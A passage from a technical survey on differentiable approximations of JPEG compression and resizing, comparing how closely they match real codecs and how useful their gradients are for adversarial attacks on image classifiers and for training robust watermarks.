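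The rounding-only STE includes this effect in its gradient, while the whole-codec STE treats the finest colour patterns as if they survived. The decoder also clips pixels to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping has a slope of zero outside that range, so the rounding-only STE passes no gradient through a clipped pixel. Reich substitutes a slope of 0.001 there, so a weak gradient still passes through. The whole-codec STE ignores clipping in its gradient. It also provides no gradient for the quality factor or the quantization table, so it cannot be used to tune them.

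### Quality 90 and quality 5

Athalye and colleagues justify using the identity as the substitute for an operation g in the backward pass by assuming that g's output is close to its input, g(x) ≈ x. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) calls this the key assumption of the attack and argues that all existing defences of this type satisfied it. Athalye and colleagues used the identity against JPEG, but how closely JPEG's output matches its input depends on the quality setting.

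Reich gives the standard rule for scaling the quantization table. For a quality factor k, the scale s is 5000/k below 50 and 200 − 2k from 50 upwards. Each entry then becomes

new entry = ⌊(s · Q + 50) / 100⌋, limited to between 1 and 255

At quality 90, s is 20, and brightness entries of 16 and 99 become 3 and 20. At quality 5, s is 1,000, and the same entries become 160 and 255, the second capped at the limit. The table below shows both settings applied to the earlier example, in which brightening a block by 8 levels raises its lowest-frequency coefficient from 37 to 101.

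| | Quality 90 | Quality 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the lowest frequency | 3 | 160 |
| 37 comes back as | 36 | 0 |
| 101 comes back as | 102 | 160 |
| Average slope between the two | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| Entry for the highest frequency | 20 | 255 |
| Smallest coefficient that survives there | about 10 | about 128 |

At quality 90, the identity's slope of 1 is close to the real response for broad shading. At quality 5, brightening the block by less than about 5.4 levels has no effect, and at that point the decoded block jumps by 20 levels, so a slope of 1 is wrong on both sides of the jump.

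The problem is worse for fine texture. At quality 5, the highest-frequency coefficient must reach 128 to avoid being rounded to zero. An attacker who can shift it by at most 53 cannot raise it from zero to that value, so no permitted change at that frequency survives compression, yet the identity gradient still gives that frequency full weight. At quality 90, a pattern of about 1.5 levels per pixel is enough to cross the threshold.

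Even at quality 90, JPEG can erase a small alteration while barely changing how the picture looks. For example, if an attacker adds fine texture with a coefficient of 5 to a smooth block, JPEG removes it completely. The identity is a good substitute only if compression leaves the alteration, as well as the picture, nearly intact. Where it does not, BPDA permits a more informative backward function, such as the cubic, which produced stronger attacks than the standard STE in Reich's tests.

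### Hiding data with the whole-codec STE

Zhang and colleagues tested their method by hiding 30 random bits in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. They compared it with Shin and Song's cubic approximation and with two cruder noise layers from HiDDeN. The first, JPEG-Mask, sets high-frequency coefficients to zero, and the second, JPEG-Drop, removes coefficients at random. The table gives bit error rates in percent, where random guessing would give 50.

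| JPEG quality | JPEG-Drop | JPEG-Mask | Drop and Mask | Cubic | Whole-codec STE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.33 | 46.23 | 46.38 | 35.68 | 31.22 |
| 25 | 48.50 | 39.48 | 41.38 | 22.00 | 16.75 |
| 50 | 47.62 | 32.77 | 38.48 | 15.85 | 12.63 |
| 75 | 46.75 | 27.22 | 37.10 | 14.03 | 12.41 |
| 90 | 46.08 | 18.57 | 34.93 | 13.81 | 12.00 |

The whole-codec STE had the lowest error at every quality. It beat the cubic by 5.25 percentage points at quality 25, its largest lead, and by less than 2 points at qualities 75 and 90. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much each method altered the images in this comparison. Larger changes usually reduce bit errors, so a more visible watermark could partly explain a lead of a few points.

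Even at quality 90, the extractor misread between three and four of the 30 bits on average. JPEG discards little at that quality, and the error rate hardly changed between qualities 50 and 90, so most of these errors probably come from the networks rather than from JPEG.

The method's clearest advantage is that it treats the codec as a black box, so the same two lines of code work for formats that nobody has made differentiable. Zhang and colleagues trained with JPEG 2000, a later, wavelet-based format, at a quality setting of 500 and measured error rates of 0.31% at that setting, 4.16% at 250 and 35.29% at 100. They trained with Google's WebP format at quality 50 and measured 12.86% there and 20.69% at quality 10. When they hid the same number of bits in each video frame, the error rates were 8.45% for MPEG-4 and 13.59% for Xvid, compared with nearly 50% without the method.

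They also trained a single network to hide one picture inside another so that the hidden picture survives JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP compression. The pixel values of the carrier pictures changed by an average of 9.13 levels out of 255. This implies a PSNR of at most about 29 dB, well below the 36 to 39 dB that Bistroń and Piotrowski measured for their watermarks.

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Deep Hiding Under Non-Differentiable Distortions for Practical Blind Watermarking*, Zhang's group separated the effects of the forward and backward passes through the noise layer and found that the forward pass contributed most of the robustness. *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (2025) still cites this finding as the reason for the group's approach.

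This is probably because the extractor is trained together with the embedder. If JPEG always erases a frequency, the extractor learns to read the message from other frequencies. Its gradients then direct the embedder towards those, even though the backward pass through JPEG is only the identity. An attacked classifier is fixed, so an attack can gain more from a backward pass that reflects the quantization table.

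*END2* (2024), a competing watermarking paper, criticises the group's later version for treating all distortion as additive noise. To state this objection exactly for JPEG, write the decoded coefficient as c + e(c), where e is the rounding error. Between jumps the output is constant, so e falls by as much as c rises, and the true slope is 1 − 1 = 0. Treating e as a constant drops the −1, the term that accounts for rounding erasing small changes in c.

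### Random noise in place of rounding

Noise can also replace rounding altogether, in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. *ReDMark* (2018), a watermarking system, trains with a JPEG layer that adds a random number u to each quotient instead of rounding it:

r(x) = x + u, with u drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

The slope is one, as with the STE, but the output is no longer a whole number. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) uses Gaussian noise in the same place and then tests its watermarks on standard JPEG.

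Uniform noise matches the typical size of the rounding error. If quotients are spread evenly between integers, the error from true rounding is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/12. Multiplying the noise by the quantization table entry makes it larger at frequencies with larger entries, as in real JPEG.

The match fails for coefficients that round to zero, which include most of the fine texture in an ordinary photograph. For a coefficient of 10 and a table entry of 99, JPEG returns 0, while the noisy version returns a random value between −39.5 and 59.5 that averages 10. The noisy version's mean squared error is 99²/12, or about 817, compared with 100 for JPEG. The noise therefore damages the image more than JPEG does, but preserves the signal on average.

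An embedder can exploit that average. A 128 by 128 pixel image has 256 blocks in each full-resolution channel. Suppose the embedder signals a 1 by setting this coefficient to 10 in every block and a 0 by setting it to −10. The noise in a single block has a standard deviation of about 29, which hides the signal. Averaging over 256 blocks reduces it to about 1.8, so the extractor can read the bit almost without error. Real JPEG sets all of these coefficients to zero, so the extractor can do no better than chance.

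*Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* replaced the rounding in JPEG with uniform noise and found the output visibly different from that of normal rounding. The same was true of stochastic rounding, which chooses a neighbouring integer at random so that the average equals the input. For example, a coefficient of 10 with a quantization table entry of 99 becomes 99 about one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 10.

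Results from neural compression suggest that neither noise nor the STE is the best choice for optimizing a single image. *Improving Inference for Neural Image Compression* (2020) adjusted the numbers that a neural codec stores for each image and compared several ways of handling their rounding. Its method, which starts with random rounding and gradually makes it deterministic, outperformed both uniform noise and the STE. The experiment did not involve JPEG's fixed transform or an attack, so its results extend to those settings only by analogy.

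*Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (2020) combines noise with smooth rounding. A decoder can invert smooth rounding alone and recover the original value, while noise alone preserves small signals on average. The paper uses the fact that rounding a number, adding noise between −0.5 and 0.5 and rounding again gives the same result as rounding once. It then replaces the rounding steps with smooth functions that become sharper during training. In the watermark example, a sharp first function would push quotients of 0.1 and −0.1 almost to zero before the noise is added, so the extractor would have far less signal to recover by averaging.

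## How closely differentiable versions reproduce real JPEG output

Early differentiable versions of JPEG focused on approximating the rounding of DCT coefficients and simplified other steps. A real encoder computes its quantization table in whole numbers and keeps every entry between 1 and 255, and a real decoder keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Leaving these steps out has little effect at medium quality settings, but at the lowest settings it produces a different image, no matter how accurately the rounding is approximated.

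### The steps that early versions left out

The encoder scales its quantization table in integer arithmetic, so it drops fractions twice, once from the scale s and once from each scaled entry. As Reich describes it, Shin and Song's version instead multiplies the table by 50/q when the quality q is below 50 and by 2 − 2q/100 when it is 50 or higher, without rounding the results or limiting their range. It doesn't limit the range of the output pixels either.

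A JPEG file contains its own quantization table, whose entries must be whole numbers. The simplified version leaves them unrounded. At quality 90, an entry of 16 becomes 3 in a real encoder and 3.2 in the simplified version, so a coefficient of 37 comes back as 36 from the real codec and as 38.1 from the simplified one with cubic rounding. The standard formula adds 50 before dividing by 100 and dropping the fraction, which rounds to the nearest whole number, so the simplified entry is off by at most 0.5. That difference hardly matters for an entry of 160 but is large for an entry of 3, so skipping the rounding matters most at high quality, where entries are small.

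Dropping the fraction of s matters much less. At whole quality settings of 50 and above, s is always a whole number. Below 50, dropping the fraction usually leaves an entry unchanged and sometimes changes it by one. At quality 28, for example, 5000/28 is 178.57, which the encoder truncates to 178, and an entry of 99 becomes 176 instead of 177.

The upper limit of 255 on quantization table entries applies only at low quality. TorchJPEG, a Python library that matches the quantization of the common JPEG library libjpeg, lists a standard brightness table with entries from 10 to 121. When that table is scaled for quality, its largest entry exceeds 255 only at quality 23 and below. The limit is part of baseline JPEG, the ordinary form of the format and the only one that TorchJPEG's quantization functions cover.

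The lower limit on quantization table entries matters only near the top of the quality range. At quality 99, an entry of 16 scales to 0.32, which a real encoder raises to 1. The simplified version therefore keeps finer detail than any real file could, but the extra detail is tiny. Even with every coefficient rounded to a whole number, the PSNR stays near 59 dB.

Clipping output pixels to the range 0 to 255 can matter at any quality. At quality 10, for example, the lowest-frequency entry in the quantization table is 80. In a plain white area, the corresponding coefficient is 1,016, which rounds to 13 steps of 80, and the inverse transform turns that into a brightness of 258. A real decoder clips this to 255. Cubic rounding without clipping returns 257.7, and an error of that size across a whole white page would limit the PSNR to about 39 dB. Clipping also matters near sharp edges, because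 JPEG leaves ripples there when it removes high frequencies, and next to white or black some of them fall outside the range.

### What happens at quality 1

At quality 1, s is 5,000 and the entry of 16 scales to 800, which a real encoder caps at 255. The table below shows what happens to a lowest-frequency coefficient of 500, which represents a block 62.5 levels brighter than mid-grey.

| | Real encoder | Uncut table, cubic rounding |
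|---|---|---|
| Table entry | 255 | 800 |
| Quotient | 1.96 | 0.625 |
| After rounding | 2 | 0.947 |
| Decoded coefficient | 510 | about 758 |
| Average brightness of the block (originally 190.5) | about 192 | about 223 |

The block comes out 31 levels too bright. An error of 31 levels in every pixel would give a PSNR of 18.3 dB. On a photograph that Reich shows at quality 1, Shin and Song's version scores 18.05 dB against the real codec, while Reich's version, which includes the missing steps, scores 36.39 dB.

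A quantization table whose entries aren't capped at 255 also leaves fewer shades. The average brightness of a block can take nine values with steps of 255, but only three with steps of 800 (roughly 28, 128 and 228), although the cubic approximation of rounding allows some variation around these values.

Quality settings 1 and 2 produce nearly the same output in the real codec because it caps quantization table entries at 255. All 64 entries in the brightness table are 255 at quality 1, and all but one are at quality 2. In a differentiable model without the cap, every entry doubles from quality 2 to quality 1, so an optimizer adjusting the quality setting would respond to a strong effect that is almost absent in the real codec.

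Testing a differentiable JPEG only at quality 50 would not reveal errors in how it scales the quantization table. At that setting the scale factor s is exactly 100, so the standard table goes into the file unchanged, with no values to round or limit. In Reich's example, Shin and Song's version scores 43.13 dB at quality 50, and Reich's own scores 43.25 dB.

In Korus and Memon's model, a simulated quality of 50 behaves like a real quality of 80. When true rounding replaced the sine-wave approximation, the model's results were equivalent to standard compression, so the mismatch comes from the rounding and not from the quantization table.

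### Adding the missing steps one at a time

The most detailed measurement of closeness comes from Reich's thesis and the conference paper drawn from it. Reich compressed the 14 colour pictures of Set14, a test collection that ranges from natural photographs to document-like images, at every whole-number quality setting from 1 to 99. The reference was the JPEG codec in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, with colour at half resolution. For each setting, Reich computed the PSNR between the outputs of the differentiable version and OpenCV. The score doesn't compare either output with the original picture, so a version that compressed more gently than OpenCV would score lower than one that matched it.

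Reich started with Shin and Song's version and added, one at a time, the steps it had omitted. The last variant uses the true operations in the forward pass and the gradients of their smooth approximations in the backward pass.

| Version | PSNR, qualities 1–99 | Qualities 1–10 | Qualities 11–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 38.10 | 29.45 | 39.19 |
| Xie and colleagues | 40.02 | 31.63 | 41.07 |
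| Shin and Song | 38.71 | 31.07 | 39.66 |
| + table entries limited to 1–255 | 39.16 | 35.10 | 39.67 |
| + table entries rounded down | 41.03 | 35.95 | 41.66 |
| + scale rounded down | 41.08 | 35.96 | 41.72 |
| + output pixels limited to 0–255 | 42.60 | 38.28 | 43.14 |
| + true operations forwards | 43.49 | 41.14 | 43.78 |

The gains appear at the expected qualities. Limiting the quantization table adds 4 dB at qualities 1 to 10 and almost nothing at higher qualities. Rounding the table entries adds 2 dB in the upper quality range, where the entries are small. Rounding the scale adds 0.05 dB overall. Reich calls the limit on output pixels the most important addition across the quality range, but rounding the table entries raised average PSNR more, by 1.87 dB compared with 1.52 dB. Each gain depends on the order in which Reich added the steps.

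Shin and Song's version loses more accuracy from the steps it omits than from its smooth rounding. Adding the four omitted steps raised the average by 3.89 dB, and switching to true operations raised it by another 0.89 dB. At qualities 1 to 10, the switch to true operations raised it by 2.86 dB, because the decoder multiplies any rounding error by the quantization table entry, which can be as large as 255 at those qualities.

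Reich et al. report headline gains over the best earlier version of 3.47 dB on average and 9.51 dB under strong compression. Both figures compare the last row of the results table with AutoJPEG, the version by Xie and colleagues (43.49 − 40.02 and 41.14 − 31.63). AutoJPEG also applies true rounding to the coefficients in the forward pass, so the gains come from handling the quantisation table and the output pixels properly. This comparison does not test whether the cubic is a better forward substitute for rounding than its rivals.

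These comparisons are weaker because some of them test Reich's versions of the methods rather than the original code. Neither Shin and Song nor Xie and colleagues had released code, so Reich reimplemented both methods. The method by Xie and colleagues had no quality setting, so Reich borrowed one from Xing and colleagues. The released code of Xing and colleagues transposed the quantization table, swapping horizontal and vertical frequencies. In the standard table, the 61 in the top right corner trades places with the 72 in the bottom left. Reich corrected this mistake before testing, so anyone using the original code may get a worse match than the 38.10 dB in the table.

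The averages also give each quality setting the same weight, although few people save photographs at quality 3. At quality settings from 11 to 99, Reich's best version improves on Shin and Song's by 4.12 dB, which reduces the typical pixel error from about 2.7 levels to about 1.7. Reich calls its output perceptually indistinguishable from OpenCV's.

Even true rounding does not reproduce JPEG output exactly. An average PSNR of 43.49 dB corresponds to a typical difference of 1.7 pixel levels. Some of this difference probably comes from integer arithmetic inside the codec and from the colour channels, which real decoders upsample in different ways. Reich's model also doesn't round the output pixels to whole numbers, but that omission alone would still give a PSNR of about 59 dB.

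### A misprint in the soft limits

To keep some gradient outside the permitted range, Reich uses a soft limit. The thesis prints it as

clip(x) = x inside the limits, and γ · x outside them, with γ = 0.001

Taken literally, this would turn a table entry of 800 into 0.8. Quality 1 would then barely quantize anything, and the coefficient of 500 would come back as 500. A pixel of 258 would become 0.258, a black dot in a white area. Reich's measurements rule this out, since adding the soft limits raised the PSNR at every stage. The function that Reich ran presumably returns a value just past the limit, for example

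clip(x) = b + γ · (x − b)

where b is the limit that x has crossed. That sends 800 to 255.5, and the coefficient of 500 returns as about 511, next to 510 from the real codec. The two formulas agree only when b is zero, as it is at the bottom of the pixel range.

Differentiable versions that limit output pixels to the valid range differ in the gradient they pass through a pixel whose computed value falls outside that range. Suppose the decoder computes 300 for a pixel whose target is 250, and the loss is the squared difference.

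| Treatment of the limit at 255 | Gradient for this pixel |
|---|---|
| No limit | 100 |
| Hard limit, slope 0 outside | 0 |
| Hard limit forwards, slope 1 backwards | 10 |
| Soft limit with slope 0.001 | about 0.01 |

Xing and colleagues use the hard limit and so lose the gradient of every pixel it clips. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* argues for a slope of one in the backward pass. It notes that without a limit, the gradient keeps growing with the computed value, although 300 and 400 would look the same in the final image. Combining a hard limit with a slope of one makes the gradient proportional to the error that remains after clipping, here 5 levels. Reich's soft limit mainly gives an optimizer the direction to move, and the gradients from other pixels will far outweigh the clipped pixel's gradient unless those pixels contribute nothing.

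Rounding down also needs a smooth substitute if the quality setting is to receive a gradient. Reich shifts the cubic to get one, since rounding x − 0.5 to the nearest whole number is the same as rounding x down, except when x is a whole number. The shifted cubic is least accurate at whole numbers, and the scale s is whole at every whole quality from 50 upwards. At quality 90, the shifted cubic returns a scale of 19.875 instead of 20. This has little effect, since after the second rounding the table entry of 16 becomes 3.006 instead of the 3 a real encoder produces.

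### Newer versions

Kornia, a computer vision library for PyTorch, includes a differentiable JPEG based on the work of Shin and Song and of Reich et al. Kornia's *Codec* documentation states that the result approximates libjpeg's output but does not reproduce it exactly, and it gives no figure for the difference. Kornia clips the output pixel values, so a pixel outside the allowed range passes no gradient.

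The same documentation recommends a quality of 99.5 for people who supply their own quantization tables, because this "scales the tables by 1". In the rule that Reich prints, however, s is a percentage. A quality of 99.5 gives s = 1, or 1%, which would shrink an entry of 200 to 2. Under that rule, a quality of 50 would leave the table unchanged. Kornia users can check which rule applies by comparing the output at both settings with a real JPEG file that uses the same table.

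Like Shin and Song's older version, BasicSR's multiplies the quantization table by a factor without rounding or limiting the product. According to the BasicSR project, its results differ slightly from OpenCV's. That is accurate at medium quality but understates the difference at quality 1.

Fardin and colleagues use their JPEG layer at qualities of 50, 75 and 90, all far above the range where the upper limit on table entries matters. The layer differs more from real JPEG files in keeping colour at full resolution, which preserves fine colour patterns that most real files lose.

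*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (2025), which presents its own attack, says that researchers have not evaluated differentiable approximations of JPEG sufficiently. Reich's 14 images remain the main evidence of how closely these approximations match a real codec.

### Testing the gradient with attacks

Reich tested how useful each version's gradient was by using it to attack ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Reich built each attack through a differentiable JPEG, then compressed the altered image with OpenCV's real codec at the same quality before classifying it. A larger drop in accuracy meant a stronger attack and a more useful gradient.

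The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, either in a single step or in ten smaller steps. Both versions changed each pixel value by at most 3 or 9 levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over JPEG qualities 1 to 99.

| Version | One step, 3 levels | One step, 9 levels | Ten steps, 3 levels | Ten steps, 9 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 53.92 | 51.25 | 43.44 | 39.59 |
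| Xie and colleagues | 41.48 | 38.29 | 25.30 | 15.03 |
| Shin and Song | 36.62 | 35.01 | 15.11 | 6.89 |
| Reich, approximations in both passes | 36.51 | 35.00 | 14.39 | 6.54 |
| Reich, true operations forwards | 36.97 | 34.79 | 15.02 | 7.22 |

Without an attack, the classifier was 66.83% accurate on the compressed pictures. Its accuracy was 71.01% at qualities 11 to 99 and 33.36% at qualities 1 to 10, where compression alone makes it mislabel many pictures.

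The versions rank quite differently by attack strength than by PSNR. Of the three earlier versions, Xie and colleagues' came closest to real JPEG output, yet its attacks were much less effective than those using Shin and Song's. Adding all four missing steps to Shin and Song's version raised its PSNR by nearly 4 dB but lowered accuracy in the ten-step attack by less than one percentage point. The typical pixel error in Shin and Song's version is about 3 levels, as much as the weaker attack may change a pixel, but that attack still succeeded.

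The missing steps do matter at the lowest quality settings (1, 2 and 3), where attacks through Shin and Song's version lost much of their strength while attacks through both of Reich's versions stayed strong. This fits the limit on table entries. At those settings even the entry of 16 scales past 255 and should be cut to 255, so an attacker who leaves it uncut optimizes against an image with the wrong brightness.

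### Why the best output does not give the best attack

The choice of rounding function affects attacks far more than the missing steps do. Reich kept the complete pipeline, changed only the function that approximates rounding and rounding down, and repeated both tests. The second column below gives the calculated mean squared distance from true rounding, assuming quotients are spread evenly between whole numbers. The accuracies are for the ten-step attack with 3 levels.

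| Function | Distance from true rounding | PSNR, 1–99 | PSNR, 1–10 | Accuracy, 1–99 | Accuracy, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.0022 | 42.60 | 38.28 | 14.39 | 7.97 |
| Linear | 0.0008 | 42.37 | 38.70 | 25.69 | 22.41 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0064 | 42.29 | 36.88 | 20.28 | 6.34 |
| Fourier | 0.0048 | 41.28 | 35.66 | 39.53 | 20.16 |
| Tanh | 0.0386 | 38.51 | 31.15 | 22.52 | 15.20 |

The calculated distances explain most of the PSNR ranking. Tanh is by far the loosest approximation and has the lowest PSNR, while the linear form is the tightest and has the highest PSNR at qualities 1 to 10. Attack strength does not follow the same ranking. The linear and cubic forms are within a quarter of a decibel of each other overall, but attacks using the linear form leave the classifier with 25.69% accuracy, compared with 14.39% for the cubic. Tanh also gives stronger attacks than the linear form, despite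 its lower PSNR.

The rounding approximations differ in their slopes. The cubic's slope is largest next to the rounding thresholds. The linear form's slope is constant, so an attacker can't use it to locate the thresholds, and the Fourier series' slope often has the wrong sign. These differences aren't visible in the output, because a function can stay within a few hundredths of the true rounding function and still have almost any slope.

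Putting the Fourier series used by Xing and colleagues into Reich's pipeline raises PSNR from 38.10 to 41.28 dB, so most of the gap in output came from the rest of their codec. Attacks remain weak, at 39.53% against 43.44%, so the poor gradient comes mainly from the series.

At qualities 1 to 10, the sigmoid produced the strongest attacks, leaving accuracy at 6.34%, compared with 7.97% for the cubic. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 3 levels can shift the lowest-frequency coefficient of a block by at most 24. With a quantization table entry of 255, that is less than a tenth of a step, so only coefficients already close to a rounding threshold can change the output. The steep sigmoid puts nearly all its gradient on those coefficients. At quality 90, where the entry is 3, a shift of 24 covers eight steps, so almost every coefficient can cross a threshold. Concentrating on the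 few that are already close then wastes most of the attack. At qualities 11 to 99, the sigmoid leaves accuracy at 22.02%, compared with 15.19% for the cubic.

Of Reich's two versions, the one that uses true rounding in the forward pass reproduces JPEG more closely (43.49 dB against 42.60), but its ten-step attacks are slightly weaker (15.02% against 14.39%). Reich reports this without explaining it. A likely reason is that the smooth version's output changes even when a coefficient hasn't moved far enough to round to a new value. If an attack raises a coefficient from 37 to 39, with a table entry of 16, the cubic's decoded value rises from 32.49 to 33.34. This slightly changes the picture the classifier receives, and so changes the next gradient. With true rounding, the decoded value stays at 32 until the coefficient reaches 40, so smaller increases don't affect the loss.

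This can't be the whole explanation, since the smooth version was also ahead in the single-step attack with 3 levels, where there is no next gradient. With 9 levels in a single step, true rounding was ahead by 0.21 points. Reich gives no error margins, and differences this small may not hold on another classifier. Reich also points out that the test cannot isolate the gradient completely, because the classifier's part of the gradient depends on the picture the forward pass produces.

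A gradient that works for attacks may be of little use for other tasks. When Salamah and colleagues trained classifiers with a JPEG layer, the cubic approximation of rounding barely changed recognition accuracy. Uniform noise lowered it by 1.7 to 14.2 points in four of their comparisons.

### How much the plain straight-through estimator loses

Reich also compared two backward passes for the version that uses the true operations in the forward pass. One was the standard STE, with a slope of one, and the other used the slopes of the cubic and the other smooth substitutes. The thesis gives accuracies of 25.30% and 7.22% respectively, both supposedly for ten-step attacks with 3 levels.

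The two numbers almost certainly come from attacks of different strength. All six figures in the row containing 7.22% match those the thesis gives elsewhere for 9 levels. For 3 levels, it gives 15.02%.

The 25.30% figure seems to be the result for 3 levels. The linear rounding function has a constant slope of 0.1, but the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so this slope should affect the attack almost exactly as a slope of one does. The linear form scored nearly the same at 3 levels, 25.69%.

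At equal strength, the smooth slopes lower accuracy by about 10 points more than the standard STE, compared with the 18 points implied by the printed figures. The advantage is still large, and it is larger under strong compression. At qualities 1 to 10, accuracy falls from 33.36% to 21.62% with the standard STE and to 8.35% with the smooth slopes.

### Gradients for the quality setting and the table

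Some uses need a gradient for the codec's settings as well as for the image, for example to find a quantization table that suits a classifier. Reich tested these gradients by measuring the average absolute difference between each differentiable version's output and OpenCV's at the same quality. If a version matches OpenCV well, this difference should be near its minimum at the correct setting, so its gradient with respect to the setting should be close to zero.

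The gradient with respect to the quality setting had an average size of 1.254 in Xing and colleagues' version, 0.955 in Xie and colleagues' and 0.587 in Shin and Song's. It was 0.022 in Reich's smooth version and 0.014 in the one that uses the true operations in the forward pass. At qualities 1 to 10, the three earlier versions all had gradients above 4, so an optimizer starting from the correct quality would immediately move away from it.

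A gradient that was zero everywhere would get a perfect score on this test, so a method can pass for the wrong reason. Reich's versions shrink the gradient for the quality setting in any case, first through the smooth rounding-down and then through the soft limit, whose slope is 0.001. At the lowest qualities, where nearly every entry is at the limit, a very small gradient is also correct, since the real codec hardly responds to the setting there.

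Reich then used these gradients to train a network that picks a quantization table for each image, given a target file size. The network learned to come close to the target, which it could not have done without a workable gradient for the table. It mostly matched existing methods at preserving the accuracy of vision models but did worse in object detection. Training was unstable until Reich added a penalty that constrained the tables, and Reich suspects this constraint kept the network from finding better ones.

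## Resizing, video codecs, social networks and cameras

An image often goes through more than JPEG compression before it reaches a classifier or watermark extractor. A website may shrink it, an app may add a filter, or someone may photograph it from a screen. Some of these operations already have a usable gradient, while others are harder to differentiate than JPEG.

| Operation | Slope with respect to the input pixels | Substitute needed? |
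|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 1 for kept pixels, 0 for removed ones | No |
| Blur | The weights of the blur | No |
| Brightness and contrast | The factor that scales the pixel values | No |
| Resizing and rotation | The interpolation weights | No |
| Saving as 8-bit pixels | Zero almost everywhere | Yes, for the rounding |
| Video codecs, social networks, camera capture | No compact formula | Yes, for the whole operation |

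The gradient for a pixel that cropping removes is zero, which is correct because changing that pixel cannot affect the result. JPEG also gives a gradient of zero, even though larger changes to a pixel do affect the result.

### Resizing and rotation

Resizing and rotation move pixels to positions that usually fall between the original ones, so software has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest pixels. If the position lies a fraction a of the way down and a fraction b of the way across the square between them, the result is

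I = (1−a)(1−b) · P₀₀ + (1−a)b · P₀₁ + a(1−b) · P₁₀ + ab · P₁₁

where P₀₀ and P₀₁ are the upper two pixels and P₁₀ and P₁₁ the lower two. The slope with respect to each pixel is its weight, for example (1−a)b for P₀₁. The formula also has a slope with respect to the position:

∂I/∂b = (1−a)(P₀₁ − P₀₀) + a(P₁₁ − P₁₀)

With upper pixels of 100 and 120, lower pixels of 80 and 140, a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the result is 110. Its slope with respect to b is 30, so moving the position a tenth of a pixel to the right adds 3 levels.

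An attacker or embedder who changes only pixel values needs only the gradient with respect to those values. The gradient with respect to position matters when the optimizer also adjusts the geometry. For a rotation by θ about the centre, the output pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the input position (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ), and the chain rule converts the gradient with respect to position into a gradient with respect to θ. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel instead of averaging four. The output still has a derivative of one with respect to that pixel, but the position is rounded, so the gradient with respect to the angle is zero. Attackers who don't know the angle or size in advance can average the gradient over many random angles or sizes.

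### Smoothing before shrinking

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, describes resizing as four steps: find where each output pixel falls in the input, collect the pixels around that position, compute their weights and add them up. In each direction, output pixel n falls at

n/s + ½(1/s − 1)

where s is the scale factor. When a picture shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, the position is 8n + 3.5, halfway between two input pixels. Plain bilinear interpolation therefore averages four pixels out of every 64 and ignores the other 60. Fine patterns can then turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. To avoid this, some libraries stretch the weights over a wider area before shrinking, which smooths the picture.

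Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python library PIL stretches its filter in this way, but OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. They used different libraries to shrink the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels, and compared each result with that of PIL's bicubic method, which uses a smoother weighting than bilinear. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) in the table compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures, and is zero when their statistics match.

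| Method | PSNR against PIL bicubic | FID against PIL bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| PIL bilinear | 45.7 dB | 0.64 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 37.66 dB | 4.34 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 37.66 dB | 4.36 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.16 dB | 7.43 |

For comparison, faces generated by StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the real ones when PIL resized both sets. By this measure, the same real photographs resized with different libraries differed more than real and generated faces did. A PSNR of 37.66 dB is within the range that Bistroń and Piotrowski measured between their original and watermarked pictures, so switching libraries can alter an image about as much as a watermark does.

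The gradient also differs between libraries, so a gradient that is exact for one resizer may not apply to another. Without smoothing, the gradient for an eightfold reduction is non-zero for only four pixels in each 8 by 8 area. An attacker who raises those four pixels by 8 levels raises the output pixel by 8. If the real system smooths by stretching the bilinear weights by a factor of eight, the four pixels have a combined weight of only about 0.055, and the output rises by 0.44.

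*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of visibly different pictures that become identical when a vision-language model's software shrinks them. One pattern adds an amount to one pixel and subtracts the same amount from the next, so averaging the two cancels the change. This works at half size with box averaging and unsmoothed bilinear resizing, but not with other tested methods such as Lanczos, which uses a wider filter with some negative weights. The method produced pairs from 48 of 200 test pictures with marks of 20 levels, and from 94 with marks of 5 levels.

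Copying the library's filter isn't always enough, because the number of resizing steps also matters. Shocher notes that halving a picture twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. Shocher tested this on 50 image crops, reducing their width from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps. With ordinary library methods, the number of steps could change both the output and a classifier's top prediction.

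### Rounding to 8 bits

Most image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Optimizers produce fractional values, which are rounded when the image is saved. This rounding has zero slope, as it does in JPEG. If an attack adds 0.4 to every pixel value of an ordinary photograph, the saved file is identical to the original, whereas an addition of 0.6 is rounded up to 1. An attack avoids this rounding error if its final changes are whole numbers.

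Rounding after resizing is less predictable because resized values are already fractional. If their fractional parts are spread evenly, a change that adds 0.44 to each output pixel before rounding will raise about 44% of the pixels by a full level and leave the rest unchanged. Rounding therefore preserves the change on average but adds noise.

This rounding hardly matters for ordinary pictures; Parmar and colleagues found that it changed FID by less than 0.01. It matters more when a reconstruction has to match an exact output. *Privacy Blur* (2025) recovers pictures from their blurred versions, including a photograph of a licence plate, by searching for an image that gives the same result when blurred. To compute gradients, it reimplements the blur routines of PIL and OpenCV in PyTorch, including their edge padding, and uses the straight-through estimator again, treating PIL's rounding steps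 as if they had a slope of one. The estimator suits pixel rounding much better than JPEG's quantization because the rounding steps are only one level high.

### Why video codecs resist a formula

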